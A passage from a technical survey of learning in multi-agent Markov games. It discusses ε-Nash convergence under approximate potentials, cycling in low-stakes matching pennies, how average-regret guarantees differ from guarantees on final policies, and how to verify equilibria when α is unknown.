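The agents all update at the same time. They could cycle if each switched fully to its best action, so each moves only partway toward it. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that at least one of the resulting joint policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The data required grows slightly faster than any polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, but not exponentially in the number of agents. The proof also assumes that every signal has some minimum probability in every state, and that the learners' policies reach the windows that their best replies would reach. The method converged in simulations of a shared wireless channel and of robots moving on a grid, and longer windows gave better approximations of the equilibrium.

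### Cycles inside the region

An approximate potential does not prevent cycling. Suppose two agents play matching pennies for stakes of 0.01, so α is 0.02. Gradient learners still circle the equilibrium, but with a step size of 0.1 each lap takes about 6,300 steps, compared with 63 when the stakes are 1. Someone who watched a few hundred steps might conclude that the learners had converged.

No agent in this game can gain more than 0.02 by deviating, but its deviations can change the other agent's payoff by much more. Suppose each agent also receives 1 whenever the other shows heads. This bonus is a dummy term, so it changes neither α nor the learning. As the agents circle, each one's probability of heads eventually swings between about 0 and 1, and so does the other's payoff. A small α therefore doesn't limit how much an agent can lose through the choices of others.

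Maheshwari and colleagues prove in their second theorem that if the game has finitely many equilibria, such cycles stay close to one of them when κ is small enough. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, and learners circle it whatever the stakes. Lowering the stakes reduces κ, but it also shrinks the agents' gains by the same factor, so the region of approximate equilibria stays the same size.

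### Good averages and bad endings

A low Nash regret does not ensure that the agents finish with good policies. If the average largest gain over 1,000 steps is 0.1, an agent could still gain 10 at each of the last ten steps. Many guarantees share this weakness:

| Work | Who updates in each step | Which policies the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, gradient method | all agents in all states | average over all steps |
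| Guo and colleagues, sequential method | one agent in one state | average over all steps |
| Etesami, fully online | all agents in the current state | average over all steps |
| Jordan and Kamgarpour | all agents | at least one joint policy |
| Das and Eksin | one agent | the final policies |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | all agents in the current state | the current policies, in the long run |

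Agents can work around an average guarantee by storing their past policies and sharing a random number. The largest gain exceeds ten times its average in at most 10% of the steps. If the agents use the random number to pick one past step and all return to their policies from that step, they have at least a 90% chance of avoiding those steps. They must agree to do this in advance, and everyone must stop learning at some point.

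### Guarantees that depend on an unknown α

The practical value of these results also depends on knowing α, which is difficult to compute for a Markov game. Guo and colleagues point out that an upper bound on α is enough for their guarantees. The step size in the square-root version of the gradient method doesn't depend on α, so agents can run it without an estimate, but then they can't tell how high the floor is. Das and Eksin assume that α is known, since the agents need a target ε above 4α.

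But we can check whether learning has succeeded without an approximate potential, which is needed only to predict success. As with strict equilibria, solving each agent's decision problem with the others' policies fixed shows how much that agent could gain by changing its policy. Das and Eksin's stopping rule includes such a test. If the process stops and its estimates are accurate, the policies are an ε-Nash equilibrium whatever α is.

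The agents could therefore start with a large ε and lower it each time the process stops. If the process runs longer than the bound allows for an assumed α, the true α must be larger. This approach can find good policies without an estimate of α, but in each round every agent must solve a full learning problem while the others keep their policies fixed.
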